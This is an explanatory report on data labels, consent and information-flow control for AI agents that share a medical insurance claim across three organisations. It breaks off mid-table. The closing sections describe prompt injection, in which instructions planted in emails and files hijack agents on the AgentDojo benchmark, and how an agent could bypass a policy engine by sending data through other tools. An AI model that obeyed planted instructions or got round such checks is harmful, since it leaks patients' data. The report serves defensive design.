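Some labels also encrypt the file, and only these still protect it when the recipient's software ignores labels. That protection ends once the file is decrypted, and encryption can also block legitimate work, as it did for the three outside assistants in Microsoft's tests.

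### Comparing and combining labels

Software can enforce labels consistently only if the partners define an order on them. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, wrote A → B to mean that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and gave the relation three properties:

- A → A. Data may always move to a place with the same label.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise, an agent could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one.
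- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same label, since anything in one may move to the other.

A relation with these properties is a partial order. It is "partial" because some labels are not comparable. For example, the psychiatric notes must not flow to a place open to the heart team, nor the heart result to a place open to the psychiatric team, so neither label is above the other.

When an agent combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result needs a label that keeps the restrictions of both. Denning used the join, the least restrictive label to which both A and B may flow. The join may itself flow to any other label to which both A and B may flow.

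For ranked levels, the join is the higher level, so a summary of an internal file and a confidential file is confidential. For reader sets, it is the intersection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text made from both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

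The join of two sets of tags is their union. In Denning's example, a file that combines medical and financial records carries both tags and may go only to places cleared for both.

In the claim dispute, the hospital, the laboratory and the insurer may all read the test order, but only the heart team and the laboratory may read the heart result. If the hospital's agent puts both into one document, only the heart team, which is part of the hospital, and the laboratory may read it. If the agent then adds a sentence from the psychiatric notes, nobody may read the document unless they belong to both the heart team and the psychiatric team. If nobody does, the empty reader set is correct, and the agent should start again without the notes.

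HL7 applies the ranked version to bundles, or collections of records sent together. A bundle is as confidential as its most confidential record, a rule that HL7 calls the "high water mark". In FHIR Chat's *Meaning of Security Labels on Bundles* (2020), one participant argued that it would be more useful for a bundle's label to apply to every record inside. A server could then write "delete after use" once instead of a thousand times. But a harmless record in a restricted bundle would also become restricted, so partners should write down which interpretation they have chosen.

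### Data with several owners

Denning's scheme does not identify whose restriction a label represents, which matters when the data comes from organisations that don't fully trust each other. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this by giving every owner a separate reader set within the label. The label on the document made from the test order and the heart result would be:

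{hospital: hospital, laboratory, insurer; laboratory: heart team, laboratory}

A reader has to be on every owner's list, so the insurer is not allowed to read this document. If the laboratory added the insurer to its list, the insurer could read the document, because it is already on the hospital's list. If the hospital's list had also left out the insurer, the laboratory's change would have made no difference. With a single merged list, nobody could tell which owner had excluded the insurer or whom to ask for access.

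When software combines two such labels, it keeps all the owners from both. If an owner appears in both, the software keeps only the entries that are in both of that owner's lists. Each owner can relax only its own part of the label. Myers and Liskov give the example of medical researchers who run patient data through a statistics package whose makers have a private database. The output depends on the patient data and the database, so at first only the makers may read it. The makers then relax their part of the label for that output only, which lets the researchers read the result without getting access to the database.

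This suits a shared workflow because the hospital never has to give control of its rules to the insurer. The patient could also be one of the owners, but a reader list would not capture her consent, because consent also limits what readers may do with the data. Myers and Liskov designed their model for conventional programs, where a compiler can check each step in advance. They also assumed that the machines could be trusted and users reliably identified, so the labels alone don't guarantee anything about an agent.

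### Firms that serve competitors

A fixed reader set doesn't work for a consultancy that advises two rival insurers. Any of its staff may handle either client's claims, but nobody should handle both. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised the rule that financial firms use for this. A firm groups competing clients into conflict-of-interest classes, and each person may access the data of at most one client in each class.

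An analyst who has opened Oil Company A's files may not open Oil Company B's, but may still open a bank's, because the bank is in a different class. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A would be off limits instead. Since permission depends on what the analyst has already opened, the system has to record every access.

Data can still get around the wall through a shared client. For example, an analyst could read Oil Company A's plans and copy them into the bank's file, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to a client's file while able to read another client's undisguised data. This rule is strict, because an analyst with access to both the oil company's and the bank's data can write to neither file. It is more practical for agents, because a firm can start a separate agent for each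 client.

But separate agents are not enough if one employee reads the output of both. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule apply to the human user rather than to each program, because otherwise anyone could evade it by opening a second program. A firm therefore needs at least as many people as there are clients in its largest conflict-of-interest class.

The later paper *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof. Brewer and Nash's scheme puts each company in a single class, which would not suit a hospital group that competes with both hospitals and laboratories. The scheme is still a sensible staffing rule, but a firm shouldn't treat it as a mathematical guarantee.

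### Mapping four levels to three

Suppose that, besides their reader sets, the hospital and the insurer each rank their files. The hospital has four levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. The insurer has three: Public, Protected and Secret. The hospital's Internal and Confidential files both have to become Protected, because Public would expose them and Secret would put them out of reach of the claims staff. The table follows a file to the insurer and back:

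| Hospital's label | Insurer's label | Label on return to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Public |
| Internal | Protected | Confidential |
| Confidential | Protected | Confidential |
| Restricted | Secret | Restricted |

The Internal file comes back as Confidential. The hospital can't tell from the label Protected whether the file started as Internal or Confidential, so it has to assume the higher level. If it assumed Internal, a Confidential file would come back as Internal, and staff not allowed to see it could open it.

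Bhardwaj and Prasad state the safety condition mathematically. Let *f* convert hospital levels to insurer levels, and let *g* convert them back. Both must preserve order, so that a more sensitive file never gets a lower label than a less sensitive one. In addition, for every hospital level *x* and every insurer level *y*:

*x* ≤ *g*(*f*(*x*)) and *y* ≤ *f*(*g*(*y*))

A round trip may raise a label but must never lower it. The mapping in the table meets this condition. A second trip changes nothing further, because Confidential becomes Protected and then Confidential again.

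With other safe mappings, a file's label can keep rising on repeated round trips. Suppose the hospital decides that Protected is too weak for its Confidential files and sends them as Secret, but leaves the rest of the table unchanged. An Internal file now goes out as Protected and returns as Confidential. On its next trip it goes out as Secret and returns as Restricted. The label has risen two levels, although nobody has edited the file and every conversion was safe.

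To prevent this, the two organisations have to design both directions together. *Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) gives a method that is simple for ranked levels. The partners first pair matching levels, keeping the same order on both sides. Here they pair Public with Public, Confidential with Protected, and Restricted with Secret. Each leftover level then moves up to the nearest paired level above it, so Internal is treated as Confidential. Mapping everything to the top level would also be safe, but hardly anyone could read the files.

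Three organisations need a further check, because a sound mapping between the hospital and the laboratory and another between the laboratory and the insurer do not always form a sound chain. The chain is sound if the laboratory levels paired in one mapping include all the laboratory levels paired in the other.

The proofs assume that each organisation's own systems already respect its labels and that data passes between organisations only through designated channels. For example, the mapping can't protect a Confidential paragraph that an agent pastes into an unlabelled email.

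### Stopping labels from rising

Raising a label by even one level causes problems. A billing clerk who wrote an Internal note may be unable to open it if it comes back labelled Confidential, and staff who lose access to their own files will look for ways around the labels.

One remedy is to keep the originator's label beside the local one. The note travels as "hospital: Internal; insurer: Protected", and when it returns, the hospital should restore its own label only if the content is unchanged. It can check this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly differ after any edit. If the insurer's agent has added a line from the fraud-check notes, the new version needs the join of both labels. HL7 already expects recipients to carry labels forward where appropriate, and notes in its guide that policies may require later holders to retain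 earlier labels.

However, labels can themselves disclose information. If a record arrives tagged "HIV", the insurer learns something without opening it. For this reason, HL7 leaves certain revealing instructions out of a bundle's overall label. A hospital could go further and attach a reference number that only its own systems can match to the original label.

Partners can also avoid conversion by agreeing on a small set of labels used only for exchanged data, each with exactly one equivalent in every organisation. This would work for the disputed claim, where every row of the map is labelled Claim. It gets harder as the partners exchange more kinds of data.

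Mismatches occur even between versions of one standard. HL7 points out that an older HL7 guide for clinical documents cannot carry three of the six levels, "unrestricted", "low" and "moderate". A system that sends a moderate record in the older format would have to raise its label to "normal", and the recipient can't tell that the label was changed unless the system also keeps the original.

### Missing and wrong labels

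All of this depends on data being labelled. In Microsoft's May 2026 tests, Copilot and three rival assistants could all read an unlabelled file containing recognisable types of sensitive information.

A missing label is also ambiguous. An early HL7 draft describes an automatic service that scans health records and labels only those in which it detects a sensitive topic. A record in which it finds nothing therefore looks the same as one it has not scanned. HL7 is also inconsistent about whether a security label can omit the confidentiality level. Its labelling guide requires the level, whereas the draft of the guide's next release makes it optional. The safest rule for a shared workflow is to keep unlabelled data from passing between organisations, and to use a separate label for data that was checked with nothing found.

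Wrong labels are harder to find. HL7 warns that an appointment record can reveal a patient's condition without mentioning a diagnosis if the clinic is known for treating addiction. The laboratory's billing list has a similar fault, since its label, Claim, does not reflect what the entry "variant confirmation" implies.

A correct label can also go out of date, because a connector's synchronised copy of a file can miss a later label change, just as it can miss a permissions change.

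### Summaries and inferences

A summary should get the join of the labels on everything the model read. Costa and colleagues use this rule in an experimental system because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped the output. The rule is safe, but it can restrict more than necessary. If the laboratory's agent has the full test report in its context, even the sentence "the first sample failed its quality check" becomes Clinical, and the insurer can't read it. Labels on individual fields reduce the problem, provided that the agent fetches only the quality-check field.

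Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* sets a similar rule for the company's own agents, whose output must inherit the most restrictive label among its sources. It warns that agents otherwise become a "label-stripping mechanism". It also tells administrators to check that labels persist, so customers shouldn't assume that inheritance works until they have tested it. Even a correct label doesn't protect content if software ignores it, as Copilot did with confidential emails in early 2026.

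"Most restrictive" is well defined only when labels are ranked. The labels on the psychiatric notes and the heart result are not ranked, so a summary of both has no most restrictive source. If software gave the summary the psychiatric team's label, that team could read about the heart result, and if it used the heart team's label, the heart team could read about the psychiatric notes. To protect both, the summary must be limited to people who are allowed to read both sources.

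The join can be too low when someone draws a conclusion from combined data. The billing list is labelled Claim and the hospital's ordering rules are labelled Open, so a conclusion drawn from both is labelled Claim, and the insurer is allowed to read it. But the conclusion is the test result, which should be Clinical. Denning's model can't detect this, because it labels combined data only by the labels of the sources, not by what someone can infer from them. The partners have to identify such combinations and change a source. Here, the laboratory could bill for a "supplementary test" and keep the exact name in a Clinical field.

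### Who may change a label

Raising a label is usually safe. In Myers and Liskov's model, any program may remove readers from a copy of the data, but only an owner may add them. An agent could follow the same rule. It can still do damage if it raises labels too readily. For example, if it marks the quality check as Clinical, the insurer never sees the evidence and doesn't pay.

Declassification is an authorised decision to give data a less restrictive label, and existing schemes let only particular people or organisations make it. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient who wants to share information more widely needs the source's explicit permission. HL7 notes that some holders of a record have no authority to reclassify it. When data has several owners, Myers and Liskov require all of them to agree to its release.

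Asking a person every time would be slow, and letting a model decide would be risky. Myers and Liskov's medical study instead uses a small trusted program that acts with the patients' authority, removes their names and relabels the remaining data. The laboratory could do the same with a program that takes a full test report and outputs only the sample number, the date, and "passed" or "failed", with the label Claim. The laboratory's staff could read every line of the program and test it on old reports before allowing any agent to use it.

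## Checking consent, purpose and contract before data moves

The hospital's test order carries the label Claim, which puts the insurer in its reader set. Suppose the insurer's agent requests the order again, this time for a review of which laboratories charge the most. The label still permits the transfer, but the patient agreed to let the organisations use her records only to settle her claim. The label would also permit the transfer after she had withdrawn her consent or the hospital's contract with the insurer had lapsed. So before data moves, someone has to check the label, the reason for the transfer, the law, and whether the consent and contract are still in force.

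### Six questions for each transfer

In one planned handoff, the hospital's agent tells the insurer's agent that the first blood sample failed its quality check. The checks for it look like this:

| Question | Answer for this transfer | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data is it? | The patient's | A page of the sample log that also lists other patients |
| What was it collected for? | Her care and, under the consent form, this claim | A request for pricing, research or model training |
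| On what legal basis may the hospital share it? | Her consent | A use that the form doesn't mention |
| Who is the recipient in law? | An organisation responsible for its own use of the data | A supplier working on the insurer's instructions |
| What does the contract permit? | Transfers among the three organisations | Any fourth organisation |
| Does the permission still stand? | Yes, when the agent sends the data | Withdrawal, expiry or the end of the dispute |

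The partners can work out most of these answers in advance, for each row of their data-flow map. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), similarly states that an organisation must document its data flows and identify the legal role of every outside party. But software has to answer the last question at every transfer. It also has to check the purpose each time, because an agent can request the same file for a new reason. Each request should therefore specify the file, the purpose and a claim number.

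Two other European authorities published on agents in 2026. In January, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) released a report of what it calls "early thoughts", which is expressly not formal guidance, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. In July, the French authority CNIL and the government advisory council CIANum published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). The Spanish document is the most detailed of the three, though it is presented as introductory. None exempts agents from existing law, and the ICO states that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

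For a European workflow, most of the relevant rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act adds little. CNIL and CIANum note that it has no specific rules for agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it doesn't adequately deal with agents that carry personal data from one setting into another.

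### Who the recipient is in law

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Two or more organisations that make these decisions together are *joint controllers*. They must agree on who meets each duty, but a person whose data they process can exercise her rights against any of them.

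An agent has no legal role of its own. To work out the organisations' roles, AEPD starts from the relationship they would have if they did the same work without agents. In one of its examples, which is close to the disputed claim, a health facility's agent automatically sends an insurer data about treatment costs, and both organisations are controllers. The insurer therefore needs its own legal basis for using the data and is directly accountable to the patient. The hospital can give the insurer instructions only as far as their contract allows.

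The laboratory's role is harder to classify. If it only runs the tests that the hospital orders and returns the results, it looks like a processor. If professional rules require it to keep its own medical records, and it decides how to use them, it looks more like a controller. National rules differ, so the partners should settle this before they connect their systems. They could also become joint controllers without intending to, for example by building a common database of disputed bills to catch duplicates.

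Suppliers are usually processors. AEPD treats an outside service as a processor if an agent sends it personal data as part of the controller's own work, which would normally include the company that hosts the agent's language model. The GDPR requires a contract with each processor and forbids a processor from bringing in another without the controller's authorisation. If the hosting company decides to train its next model on the hospital's prompts, it becomes a controller for that use because it is using the data for its own purposes. AEPD also warns that the hosting company's logs can collect personal data from every task the agent performs, even when the tasks are unrelated.

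A service that receives no personal data, and can't link what it receives to a user, has no role under data protection law. The timeline of the dispute leaves out the patient's name, but it is still personal data if the document-formatting company could reasonably identify her from the dates and the claim number. In that case, the company needs a processor's contract.

Agents can also create new legal relationships. AEPD gives the example of an agent that accepts terms or gives consent on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. If a hospital's agent did this with a formatting tool, it could bring in a fourth organisation before anyone had read the terms. AEPD's remedies include keeping a catalogue of approved services and barring agents from giving consent without some form of control.

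### Consent and the other legal bases

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, the protection of someone's vital interests, and legitimate interests. Health and genetic data need a second justification, because the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care and legal claims.

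Replacing an employee with an agent doesn't by itself require a new legal basis. AEPD describes an employee who books travel by consulting several outside services. If an agent run by the same organisation consults the same services, the processing is the same. Any extra processing by the agent, such as saving each traveller's habits for future trips, needs its own legal basis.

An organisation that relies on legitimate interests has to identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it, so it can't use this basis just because the data would help an agent. The partners should choose a legal basis for each use before work starts. If the insurer asks the patient for consent and then claims a different basis when she refuses, it never offered her a real choice.

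The organisations in the invented case rely on consent, but a real hospital and insurer might not. The insurer might process the claim under its contract with the patient and keep payment records because the law requires it. An agent that checked only for consent would then block lawful transfers, so the record it checks should state the legal basis for each use.

### Purpose limitation and minimisation

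*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation collects personal data for specified purposes and doesn't reuse it in ways incompatible with them. *Data minimisation* means that it uses only the data the purpose requires. CNIL (2026), in a summary of the core principles, asks for a "precise, lawful and fair purpose" and for information "strictly necessary" to it.

Agents make both harder to apply. CNIL and CIANum point out that developers design agents for many kinds of task, which makes it difficult to say exactly what processing an agent carries out. An organisation might respond by writing a purpose broad enough to cover anything, which the ICO lists among the new risks. "Managing the customer relationship" would cover studying the patient's habits as well as settling her claim. A narrower purpose, such as "Resolving the duplicate charge on this claim", lets a reviewer check whether a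 request fits it.

The GDPR allows some reuse of data for a new purpose. An organisation has to consider, among other things, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences would be for the person. Raising a patient's premium based on a claim file would be very hard to justify this way. Even where reuse is lawful, AEPD notes that organisations must inform the person before it starts.

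Minimisation applies to what an agent reads as well as what it sends. AEPD's example is an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which would expose every other guest, or ask the organiser about that one employee. Similarly, the hospital's agent can ask the laboratory whether one sample failed instead of requesting a day's log. AEPD applies the same reasoning to memory. A customer-service agent may learn from past complaints, but it may not need the names of the people who made them.

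The US law HIPAA has a similar rule called *minimum necessary*. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. The rule covers disclosures for payment, which generally don't need the patient's authorisation under HIPAA. It doesn't cover disclosures to a doctor for treatment, or those the patient has formally authorised. The GDPR's principle has no such exemptions, so a signed consent form doesn't entitle the hospital to send the whole record.

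HIPAA also lets a hospital assume that an insurer's request covers only the minimum necessary data, if that assumption is reasonable. This is sensible between trained staff but risky between agents, because an agent that asks for "all documents relating to the claim" may not have judged what is necessary. The hospital's software should compare each request with the data-flow map, even if it comes from a trusted partner.

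### Permission that software can read

To check a signed form, software needs its facts in separate fields. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, the idea of building rules on purpose and consent into the data system goes back to "Hippocratic databases", which attached purpose and consent to stored data and checked them at each access. A related method, purpose-based access control, compares the reason for a request with the purpose for which the data was collected.

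The patient's form would become a *consent record* with her identity, the organisations involved, the data covered, the purpose, the start and end dates, and a status such as "active" or "withdrawn". It should also identify the version of the form she signed, because the GDPR requires a controller to be able to prove consent. ISO/IEC TS 27560 sets out a general structure for these records, and HL7 has a consent format for health data.

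The partners also need to define purposes the same way. "Claims handling" might include fraud investigation at the insurer but not at the hospital. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium maintains, arranges purposes from broad to narrow. Software can then treat permission for one purpose as covering the narrower purposes beneath it, so permission to settle a claim would cover checking a duplicate charge. Permission to check the charge would not extend to a broader purpose, such as everything the insurer calls claims handling. Standard purposes are often too general for a single dispute, so the record also needs the claim number.

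A *usage policy* states what a recipient may do with the data. In the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard from 2018, a policy consists of rules, which are permissions, prohibitions or duties. Each rule names an action and the data it applies to, and can also name the parties and set conditions such as a purpose or a date. The hospital could permit the insurer to read the quality-check result for this claim, prohibit it from passing the result on, and require it to delete the result when the claim closes.

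Rules can conflict, for example if one permits sharing with suppliers and another prohibits all onward sharing. An ODRL policy can specify whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence. If it doesn't, a conflict voids the whole policy. The partners should therefore specify that prohibitions take precedence, so that a drafting mistake can't leave the data without a policy.

European data spaces use this approach. A data space is a set of common rules and software that organisations in a field such as health or manufacturing use to exchange data. In those that follow the Dataspace Protocol, each participant runs a program called a connector. The provider's connector offers data under an ODRL policy, the recipient's connector accepts the offer or proposes other terms, and the transfer starts only after both have recorded an agreement. This agreement binds the organisations but doesn't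 show that the patient consented, so the hospital's connector still has to look up her consent record.

### What a policy can't enforce after delivery

Until the hospital sends the data, its own software decides whether the transfer goes ahead. Afterwards, much of the policy depends on the insurer:

| Rule | What the hospital can check before sending | What depends on the insurer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
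| Only the insurer may read the data | The identity of the insurer's system | Which employees and agents open it |
| Only for this claim | The purpose given in the request | What the insurer actually uses it for |
| No passing on | Whether the insurer has accepted the ban | Whether an agent forwards a copy or a summary |
| Delete when the claim closes | Whether the insurer has accepted the duty | Deletion from files, memories and backups |

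A *sticky policy* travels with the data and states how others may use it. Lahjouji and Colaco present it as a way to extend data controls across organisations. It works only if the recipient's software reads and enforces the policy. A summary of the data can also lose its policy, just as it can lose its label.

Encryption gives the hospital somewhat more control. If the insurer has to request a key each time it opens the file, the hospital can refuse the next request, but it can't recover text that an agent has already read. For stronger control, the hospital can keep the data on its own systems and answer narrow questions about it. AEPD mentions secure processing environments, where the organisation running the environment supervises what others do with the data, including any export. Such an environment would be excessive for one failed blood sample, but it could suit an insurer that wanted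 to study thousands of test results.

For everything else, the hospital relies on the contract, on audits and on the insurer's own legal duties. A machine-readable policy is still useful because it gives an honest partner's software precise instructions and makes it harder for a dishonest partner to claim a misunderstanding.

### The patient withdraws while an agent is working

By 10:00 one morning, the insurer's agent has read the test order and the quality-check result. It has saved a summary to memory and sent another to the insurer's payment agent. It is waiting for the hospital's agent to explain why the doctors ordered a repeat test. At 10:05 the patient withdraws her consent on the hospital's website.

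Under the GDPR, her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier transfers unlawful, but any processing that relies on her consent has to stop. She can also have the data erased if there is no other legal basis for keeping it. The insurer may be able to keep some of it, for instance to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. If the hospital erases data it has disclosed, it must tell each recipient unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

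The withdrawal has to reach all of these places:

| Where | What should happen | How the message can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's consent record | Status changes to "withdrawn" | The website sends a note to a clerk, who updates the record the next day |
| Hospital's agent | Stops answering the insurer | The agent checked consent only when the task began |
| Laboratory's agent | Stops answering questions about the sample | The laboratory has no link to the hospital's consent record |
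| Insurer's agent | Halts the task and stops using the data in its context | The notice arrives as ordinary text, and the model carries on |
| Insurer's agent memory | Deletes the summary or blocks its use | The summary has no claim number, so a search misses it |
| Insurer's payment agent | Halts and deletes its copy | Nobody recorded that it had received a summary |
| Company hosting the insurer's model | Deletes stored prompts as its contract requires | Its logs have a fixed retention period |
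| Backups and search indexes | Remove the data or block its return | A restored backup brings the summary back |

The partners need to treat an agent's context and memory separately. CNIL and CIANum explain that context disappears when the process ends, whereas memory persists and can feed later tasks. Ending the insurer's task would therefore clear the context but leave the summary in memory. CNIL and CIANum give the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and then can't easily confirm that the agent's memory no longer holds the file's contents. They add that a person may not know which agent collected the data, whether it has been passed on, or which organisation to ask. The patient will probably contact the hospital, so the partners should agree that notice to one of them counts as notice to all.

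*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes the same failure. After a person revokes consent, a second agent may keep working as if the consent still held, and other recipients may already have stored the data.

Making permission expire unless someone renews it can limit the damage. Suppose the hospital issues permissions that last fifteen minutes, and the insurer's software halts the agent when one runs out. Even if the notice never arrives, the agent stops by 10:20. But a fault in the hospital's consent system would halt every open claim. Expiry also doesn't affect copies already saved. For those, each handoff should include the number of the consent record, and each organisation should keep a list of where it sent the data. The hospital can then ask every recipient for confirmation and follow up with those that don't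 reply.

AEPD wants people to be able to change their consent as well as withdraw it, with separate choices for types of data, uses and recipients. The patient might let the insurer finish using the quality check but forbid any further use of the test order. This is fairer to her than an all-or-nothing choice, but it also gives the agents more combinations of permissions that they could get wrong. One agent may already have merged both items into a single summary.

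### Why asking at every step fails

Most consent procedures assume that a person agrees to one action by one service. The Valencia workshop uses a restaurant booking to show how agents can violate this assumption. An agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The first restaurant still has the address, and it may be one the user would rather have avoided.

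According to the workshop paper, asking the user before every step would probably fail for the same reason cookie banners did, because people get used to clicking "accept". The patient in the claim dispute would have to approve at least four planned handoffs, plus any retries, and decide whether an insurer needs the date of a quality check. Even after answering every question, she might not understand what she had allowed.

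The paper suggests asking the person only about highly sensitive decisions, and requiring her to prove her identity instead of pressing "yes". Ordinary program code would block those actions until she did, while the model remained free to plan the rest. This is the most practical of the proposals for a shared workflow, but somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are sensitive. Sharing the laboratory's list of billed tests would probably not count as sensitive, even though the list helped to reveal the test result.

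Another proposal is for the agent to learn what the user wants and ask only when its actions depart from the expected path. The paper leaves open how large a departure should trigger a question. The agent also has to build a detailed picture of the user, which itself intrudes on the privacy it is meant to protect. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a model's prediction that the patient would agree doesn't count as consent, however accurate it is.

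AEPD suggests that people could keep lists of uses they allow and uses they refuse. Software can easily apply these lists, and they work well when the parties are known. They work less well when an agent's first choice of service fails and it turns to an unfamiliar one, which will be on neither list. Refusing by default is the safe response, but it leaves some tasks unfinished.

An organisation could also rely on a legal basis other than consent. The patient would then not be asked repeatedly, but she could no longer stop the processing simply by withdrawing consent. She may have a right to object under some of the other bases, though the organisation can sometimes override her objection.

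These proposals come from expert discussion and regulatory advice, and no trials have tested how patients or agents would behave under them. For the claim dispute, it seems reasonable to ask the patient for consent once, for a narrow purpose and named organisations, and to ask again only if the purpose or a recipient changes. But the heart panel looks for an inherited disease, so its result may also reveal something about her brothers and sisters, who have not consented. The workshop paper raises group consent for cases that involve several people, but does not settle whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect someone who never dealt with the agent.

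## Enforcing labels while agents run

Access control decides whether an agent may open a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls it a "gate" because it can only allow or deny access. A gate can keep a file out of an agent's context, but it doesn't control what the agent does with the text after opening the file. This is a problem for the hospital's agent, which often needs one file that the insurer may read and another that it may not.

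Information-flow control deals with the later steps. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as agents copy, combine and summarise the data, and blocks any action that would violate the label. This is easier in conventional programs, whose code shows which inputs can affect which outputs, than in language models, which provide no such record.

### How FIDES tracks labels

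Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed a system called FIDES in 2025 to apply information-flow control to agents. A model can only request a tool call, such as sending an email, and FIDES puts its check between that request and the action:

1. A tool returns data with a label. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own.
2. The software adds the data to the context and gives the context the join of its old label and the new one, which keeps the restrictions of both.
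3. The model writes its next output, which takes the context's label.
4. If the output is a request for a tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rule for that tool, then runs the tool or refuses.

For a tool that sends data, let *S* be the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of people or organisations that would receive the message. Every recipient has to be a permitted reader:

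*R* ⊆ *S*

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. A combined text is untrusted if any part of it is. The policy engine can refuse consequential actions, such as payments, whenever the context contains text that an outsider could have planted. A shared workflow needs this integrity label as well as the reader set, because a planted instruction can lead an agent to send a harmful message to a permitted reader.

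The policy engine is ordinary program code, so the same labels always produce the same decision, whatever the model has written. But if the labels are wrong, the decision can be wrong too. For emails, Costa and colleagues took the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, and they note that someone may have shared the email more widely. All data the agent sends must also go through the engine. If the agent can run commands on a computer with an open network connection, for example, it can send data without using its email tool and so avoid the check on that tool.

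### A message that the check blocks

Suppose the insurer asks one more question before it pays: did the first run of the heart panel produce a result that the hospital could have used? The hospital's billing office gives its agent this question together with the payment record, which lists the agreed price of each test. Only the hospital and the insurer may read the payment record. The agent then fetches the laboratory's failure report, which explains what went wrong with the first sample and names the equipment and staff involved. Only the hospital and the laboratory may read the report. The context now has this label:

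{hospital, insurer} ∩ {hospital, laboratory} = {hospital}

From this point, only the hospital may read what the agent writes. When the agent tries to send a message to the insurer, *R* is {insurer} and *S* is {hospital}, so the policy engine blocks it. The engine would also block a message to the laboratory, because the agent might include the agreed prices. The model receives the refusal as a tool result, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

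The engine would refuse even a message that said only "We have received your question", because it checks the label and not the wording.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar case with email. Alex's agent is answering unread emails, including one from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see those figures. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the software could send the reply.

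### Hiding data and releasing a short answer

The block protects the failure report but leaves the insurer's question unanswered. FIDES can avoid the block by keeping the report out of the context. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as "report_1". The context keeps the label {hospital, insurer}, so the agent can still write to the insurer.

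The agent can also use the report without reading it. It can request a tool call that files "report_1" in the hospital's archive, and the software replaces that name with the report's text when it runs the tool. If the agent tries to attach "report_1" to a message for the insurer, the policy engine checks the report's own label and blocks the call.

Answering the insurer requires reading the report. FIDES uses a second model for this, which has no tools and therefore can't send anything. The agent supplies a question, the name of the variable and the form of the answer. For the question "Did the first run produce a usable result?", the form would be yes or no. The software can use a technique called constrained decoding to restrict the second model's output to that form. The software then stores the answer in a new variable, whose label records both the permitted readers and the type of answer.

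The answer's reader set is still {hospital}, because the answer draws on the agent's context and the report. Sending it to the insurer is therefore a declassification, which the hospital and the laboratory have to authorise. They could agree in advance that the insurer may receive a yes-or-no answer to this question, and write that exception into the policy engine. The agent would then send "no" without revealing the equipment or staff names.

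A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information. A choice among *k* fixed options conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among four conveys up to two. A series of *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Sixteen answers would be enough to find a patient's date of birth within a given century, because a century has about 36,500 days and 2¹⁶ is 65,536. The exception should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

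Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal the entire secret. For example, the answer to "Did the panel find a variant linked to disease?" is exactly what the insurer isn't allowed to know. The type in a FIDES label doesn't distinguish this question from the harmless one, so the partners have to approve the wording of each question. The second model can also misread the report and give the wrong answer.

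FIDES doesn't stop a recipient from drawing conclusions from the agent's actions. If the hospital's agent books a genetic counsellor only when the heart panel finds a variant, anyone who can see the booking can guess the result, even if the booking doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would practically mean barring an agent from every openly visible tool once it had read anything confidential.

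### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether instructions planted in emails, files and web pages can hijack an agent doing simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. In the main tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES when both ran without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. These counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

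The checks also stopped legitimate work. This table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
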